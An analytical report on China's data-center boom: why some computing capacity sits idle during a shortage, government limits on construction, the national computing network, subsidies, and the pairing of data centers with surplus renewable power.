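
Mixing chips causes particular trouble in training, because the chips divide each step of the calculation and must exchange results before starting the next. If half of them take twice as long, the whole cluster runs at their speed unless engineers divide the work unevenly. A center with 5,000 chips of one kind and 5,000 of another is therefore not equivalent to a cluster of 10,000 identical chips, although the national statistics count the two equally. Mixing causes less trouble in inference, because the operator can send each request to whichever group of chips is free, but engineers still have to make the model work on every type.

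CAICT reports that China Telecom's Guangdong branch adapted DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model to Huawei chips in the Shaoguan cluster, raising output per chip by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3. Without this tuning, the same hardware would produce only 23% to 40% as much. A customer who needs the model's output should be willing to pay at most that share of the tuned machine's rent for an untuned one, and less if it has to hire engineers to do the tuning. This helps explain why operators cannot always fill a center by offering a modest discount.

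Some western centers don't have enough AI chips to offer. Irene and Nick quote a Communications Weekly finding that some western hubs still have mainly general-purpose computing equipment. That equipment suits the storage and back-office work in the 2021 plan, but it can't replace the GPUs AI companies want, however cheaply it runs.

### Idle machines during a shortage

The hundreds of projects from the 2023–24 boom are a more likely cause of much of the fall in computing rents than DeepSeek's R1, which made an existing problem worse. If DeepSeek had destroyed the demand for computing, rents should have fallen after R1 and stayed low. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips rented for 75,000 yuan a month, down from a peak of around 180,000. But R1 was only two months old then, and Che had reported a glut and mismatched GPUs in October 2024.

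Prices turned upward in 2026, when Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all raised what they charged for cloud computing, in some cases by more than 30%, according to *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (Economic Daily, 2026). They did so even though China's intelligent computing capacity roughly tripled between June 2025 and July 2026, from 788 to 2,450 exaflops. More expensive components may explain part of the increases, but it seems unlikely that all three companies could have raised prices if there had been too few customers for their chips.

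The demand came largely from inference, the running of trained models. According to official figures reported by The Next Web, China's daily token use had reached 140 trillion by March 2026, compared with roughly 100 billion in early 2024. The computing required grew less than this 1,400-fold increase because newer models need fewer calculations per token. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the shortage of advanced capacity to the spread of language models and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. Cheap models like R1 probably contributed to this growth, since an agent that makes hundreds of calls is affordable only if each call is cheap, although R1 also reduced small companies' demand for training.

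Liang also reports that parts of China's lower- and mid-tier capacity remained underused because of incompatible software, poor matching of buyers with sellers, and weak scheduling. Zheng Zheng called the coexistence of surplus and shortage "the real problem" at the November 2026 conference where he proposed new measures of use. According to Yicai Global, he attributed the problem to mismatches in chip type, time and place.

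He uses "chip type" to mean that training needs large clusters of GPUs while inference needs small blocks. A company that needs 10,000 identical chips cannot use 30 centers with a few hundred assorted ones each, however low the rent. This mismatch, together with the software problem, seems the best explanation for why some chips go unrented even in a shortage.

Demand varies over the day, so machines sit idle at times even when they have customers. Inference centers are short of capacity at peak hours and have plenty at night, and Zheng says operators don't even out the load by charging less off-peak. This lowers only effective utilization, so it can't explain empty racks. CAICT suggests using the same chips for inference at busy times and training at quiet ones. That would work only at centers with customers for both and chips suited to both.

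Zheng says that regions with cheap power lack customers, while regions with customers lack power. The Digital China Summit (2026) adds that most of the roughly 1,000 AI companies behind the rise in token use are in the east. But location alone doesn't predict which centers will be idle. Ulanqab, on the grasslands, had 22 computing projects under construction in October 2026, and its few very large tenants knew what they wanted to run there. A new center in Zhengzhou, a city of more than ten million people, still had to persuade companies to try it. Sixth Tone reported that the center was giving local technology companies vouchers for free computing.

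Tencent's Xie Rendong told the same conference that demand was growing three times faster than supply. Xie's employer sells computing and benefits when customers fear a shortage, but the price increases also suggest that demand is outpacing supply. If he is right, some idle centers may find customers because the better ones are full. Sixth Tone compares them to the optical fiber that American companies laid in the 1990s, up to 95% of which stood unused until internet traffic grew. The comparison fits the buildings and their power connections, which last for decades, much better than the chips, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. An operator who waits five years for customers may have to replace the chips, which are the most expensive part of the center.

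## How the government responded

Since 2024 the government has limited new construction, set up platforms to sell idle capacity, and subsidized customers and operators. In 2026 it added energy plans that give inland provinces another reason to build.

### Limits on building

The July 2024 action plan that set the 60% national minimum for racks in use also has a rule for individual cities. If a city's data centers have been open for more than a year and fewer than half of their racks are in use overall, officials should "in principle" not plan a new cluster or any large or very large center there. The NDRC, MIIT, the energy administration and the National Data Administration share responsibility for the rule.

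This rule is more useful than the national target because officials can apply it to a project before construction starts. If it had existed in 2021, it would probably have blocked the expansion of Zhongwei, where data centers were two-thirds idle. But it counts only racks, and it doesn't cover small centers, which were often the idle ones.

In July 2025, Reuters reported that the NDRC had tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. One source said that a project would also need an agreement with a buyer and a minimum utilization ratio, but did not give the thresholds. The nationwide count of computing capacity in spring 2025 included planned and half-built centers as well as finished ones, so the NDRC should be able to compare a proposal with what a city already has.

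Requiring a purchase agreement targets investors who built before they had customers and assumed that the state would buy the capacity. But a project could meet the requirement without a real customer if a city had its own investment company promise to buy capacity it doesn't need. A utilization ratio is only a forecast until the center opens, so officials can use it to stop a bad project only if they are willing to doubt it.

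Xi Jinping put political pressure on local officials. At a high-level party meeting, he named AI, computing power and new energy vehicles and asked, according to The Strategist, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" He also warned against officials who invest recklessly and leave their posts before the debts appear. His remarks set no rule, but local officials had been building data centers partly to improve their political standing, and criticism from Xi weakens that motive.

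The rules on location have also become stricter. Under the 2024 plan, developers of large centers were to give priority to the hubs' clusters. By November 2025, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that new large facilities must in principle be inside those clusters and that small, inefficient ones would be merged or closed, according to China Energy News's *多措并举推动算力产业节能降碳* (2025). Yet the huge computing park that Shatian announced in July 2026 is well outside Guangdong's designated cluster at Shaoguan. Either Shatian has an exemption or the "in principle" rule allows broad exceptions.

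The Star reported in September 2026, citing BloombergNEF, that large projects now need national approval before construction. This is the strictest limit and the least documented. The article does not identify the policy document, the approving agency or the size threshold, and no official text seems to be public. Two months earlier, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumors that the NDRC, MIIT and other regulators had circulated guidance on which types of data center local governments may build. The two reports may describe the same policy.

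None of this has reduced construction overall. 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026), an incomplete count of public tenders, found that the number and value of data center contracts above 100 million yuan both rose by more than 18% in the first seven months of 2026. Large contracts would grow even if the rules worked perfectly, because the rules are meant to replace many small centers with fewer large ones. The cancellations that Reuters counted don't prove that the rules are working, because most of the 18 months they cover came before the review.

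China was supposed to meet the 60% target by the end of 2025, but the government does not appear to have published a national rate for that date, so it is unknown whether it did. The rough estimates from power data, 42% and 60%, can't show this because they measure electricity rather than racks, but they give no reason to think that China passed the target comfortably.

The action plan also required the hubs to receive at least 60% of the computing capacity added by the end of 2025. We can't check this with official figures, because the agencies seem to have changed how they count the hubs' capacity. Those figures show the hubs gaining more than 1,330 exaflops of intelligent computing in the year to March 2026, but the national totals in China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) imply that the whole country gained only about 1,130.

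### One job on the national computing network

To fill centers that already stand empty, the government is setting up a national computing network through which a customer anywhere in China could rent capacity in any connected center. MIIT's 2025 plan for the network, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aimed to have common standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, along with national, regional and industry platforms that connect the leading companies' public computing capacity. Under the plan, most public capacity in the country should be connected by 2028. Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, told a conference in 2025 that users would state how much computing and network capacity they need without having to think about the chips.

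Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to rent 64 AI chips for a week to adapt an image model using 100 terabytes of pictures (the numbers are invented). A center in Guizhou has the chips free.

A data center first has to register its capacity. According to a 2026 notice from Shanghai's industry and telecoms regulators, every platform obtains unique codes from a single national node, and capacity needs a code to enter the market. The code records the machines' owner, location, type and specification. It doesn't record whether anyone has tuned the software on them, which can change their output several times over.

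The platform then matches the job to a center by searching the codes, checking which machines are free and looking for a network route. The match is only as reliable as the center's latest status report. If the center has just rented out 20 of the 64 chips, the company may have to split the job between two sites, and a job that exchanges data at every step runs poorly when split. For the same reason, a platform can find customers for small blocks of chips but can't combine dozens of small centers into the large cluster that a big AI company wants.

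Moving 100 terabytes of data takes more than nine days at one gigabit per second, longer than the job itself, and 22 hours at ten gigabits. MIIT's plan therefore calls for faster transfer protocols, more bandwidth and direct routes between hubs. By mid-2026 China had built more than 70 of these routes, or computing corridors, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Transmission costs also differ between east and west, which can cancel the saving on power, according to The Strategist. A company sending its data must also trust a center it has never dealt with. The plan directs the parties to define who is responsible for protecting the data but leaves the terms to them.

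The job may fail when it runs if the company wrote its program for Nvidia chips and the center has Huawei's. To address this, the plan calls for packaging programs in a standard form and building libraries of basic operations, such as multiplying matrices, for each type of chip. Someone has to write and tune these operations for every chip, and a missing one can stop the program or slow it badly. The plan also calls for clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different types to train one model together, which is much harder.

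The plan proposes charging by the chip-hour or machine-hour, but one chip can do far less work in an hour than another. If the Guizhou center charges half as much per hour but the job takes 2.5 times as long, the company pays 25% more. A fair price would have to reflect the work done. Securities Times reports that MIIT intends to issue a guide to computing standards, including standards for market pricing.

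The network now exists at least as a marketplace. In September 2026 China Daily reported that the national platform had more than 10,000 enterprise users and over 200 providers offering more than 2,000 computing products. MIIT's separate system of nodes had 17 approved regional members. The announcement gives no figure for chip-hours sold, so it's unclear how much computing the platform's users rent. The number of providers seems small compared with the 7,000 licensed centers, although one provider can run many centers.

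*截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports that a national monitoring and scheduling platform covered 1,450 of China's 2,450 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of July 2026. Officials can therefore observe 59% of the total, but the platform may have scheduled very little of it, and the figure doesn't show how much was idle.

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, was one of the first places to connect to the network, and its platform links with Beijing, Wuhu and Guizhou. In an otherwise glowing article on the statistics bureau's website, 廉 (2026) concedes that the city still needs breakthroughs in utilization and in the efficiency of cross-region scheduling. This is significant because Hohhot already has cheap power, short delays to Beijing and a working connection to the network.

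### Vouchers and power subsidies

Since 2023, local governments in both eastern and western provinces have also issued computing vouchers, which cover part of a customer's bill. The Strategist reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer western places, so the vouchers may help keep customers where they already are.

Vouchers can persuade a small company to try a local center, but they can't create enough demand to fill a hub. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them, within a yearly fund of 128 million yuan for computing and AI. At the March 2025 rent of 75,000 yuan a month for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, that would pay for about 56 servers for a year. Together they supply roughly 0.44 exaflops. Hohhot had more than 125 exaflops by the end of 2025, so vouchers that paid the whole bill would fill less than 0.4% of its capacity. If they paid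 a third of each bill, they could support about 1%, and some of those customers would have come anyway.

In November 2025, according to The Strategist, China began offering data center operators discounts of up to 50% on electricity if they use Chinese chips. These chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and restrictions had stopped China's large technology companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. The discounts would make sense even if every center were full, because operators would still face higher power bills for using the chips that Beijing prefers. The Strategist, however, takes the discounts as further evidence of weak demand.

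The effect of the electricity subsidies depends on whether the data center already exists. ChinaTalk estimates that electricity is about 5% of a new AI center's total cost over three years, so halving the power bill saves about 2.5%, too little to make a badly planned project viable. Once the owner has paid for the building and chips, however, electricity is about 90% of the remaining cost, and halving the bill cuts that cost by about 45%. The operator could then accept jobs at prices that would previously have lost money. The subsidies could therefore increase the use of existing centers, although nobody seems to have published a measurement of this.

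It also fits badly with the 2024 action plan, which ordered a cleanup of the electricity discounts that local governments had introduced on their own for energy-intensive industries.

### Data centers as buyers of surplus power

The grid can't use a growing share of China's wind and solar power. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, reports that the share of available wind power used fell from 95.9% in 2024 to 94.3% in 2025, and the share of solar from 96.8% to 94.8%. The five-year energy plans issued in 2026 include data centers as part of the solution. The June plan for the energy system calls for officials to coordinate energy resources with the construction of computing facilities. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) notes that the previous plan discussed building data centers efficiently, whereas this one treats computing as electricity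 demand to be connected to clean power.

A second plan, covering renewable energy, followed in July. DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) describes it as "requiring" new data centers to be planned alongside renewable power projects. The Chinese wording, as National Business Daily summarizes it, is softer, since officials are to guide (引导) new centers toward joint planning.

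One method is a direct line from a wind or solar farm to a data center. Local authorities had approved 12 such projects by the end of September 2026, according to 央广网's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). Huanqiu's *算电协同成为业界关注热词* (2026) reports that a 500-megawatt solar plant began supplying Zhongwei's data center park in May. Solar plants typically average about 20% of their maximum output over day and night, so this one would supply about 100 megawatts, a quarter of what one 400-megawatt AI center can draw.

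In principle, using up surplus power and preventing overbuilding are compatible goals. Empty racks use no electricity and idle chips use much less than busy ones, so energy planners should want full data centers as much as the NDRC does.

In practice, the goals of using surplus power and avoiding underused data centers can conflict over where to build. Surplus power is a reason to choose Gansu or Xinjiang even if no customer has asked for a center there, and it gives local officials a new argument for projects that the 2025 review was meant to stop. A direct line from a power plant to a center increases the potential losses, because if the center fails, the plant loses its buyer too. The rule that new centers in the hubs get over 80% of their electricity from renewable sources is more flexible, because operators can meet it by buying certificates instead of building beside a solar farm.

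The goals also conflict over when to run the machines. Under the July plan, officials are to find computing work that can shift in time and place to suit the power supply. But if a center ran only during six sunny hours a day, its chips would be in use 25% of the time instead of the 60% that ChinaTalk assumes. The building and chips would cost 2.4 times as much per unit of work, while free electricity would save only 5% of the original total cost. Moving some flexible jobs to midday therefore makes sense only if the AI chips keep running at other hours.

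Planners' high forecasts of data centers' power demand add to the risk. An official at the energy administration forecasts that computing will use 800 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 6% of China's electricity. BloombergNEF expects 329 terawatt-hours, or 2.4%. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in what they count, because their figures for 2025 are already far apart. The official forecast assumes growth of at least 100 terawatt-hours a year, which implies up to 300 in 2025, while BloombergNEF starts from about 131. Still, a province that plans its solar farms around the higher forecast has more to lose if data centers buy less power than expected.

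Meanwhile, Beijing is asking for more investment. At its half-year meeting on July 30, 2026, the NDRC called for "orderly" construction of computing facilities, but also for an end to the fall in investment and for coordinated work on six national infrastructure networks, including the computing network. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centers using 80% Chinese technology. Spread evenly, the $295 billion would come to $59 billion a year, about 17 times the state procurement that Reuters found for 2024. The plan could avoid repeating the earlier boom if the money goes to a few large clusters with committed tenants. Hohhot planned to raise its capacity from 125 to 400 exaflops by the end of 2026.
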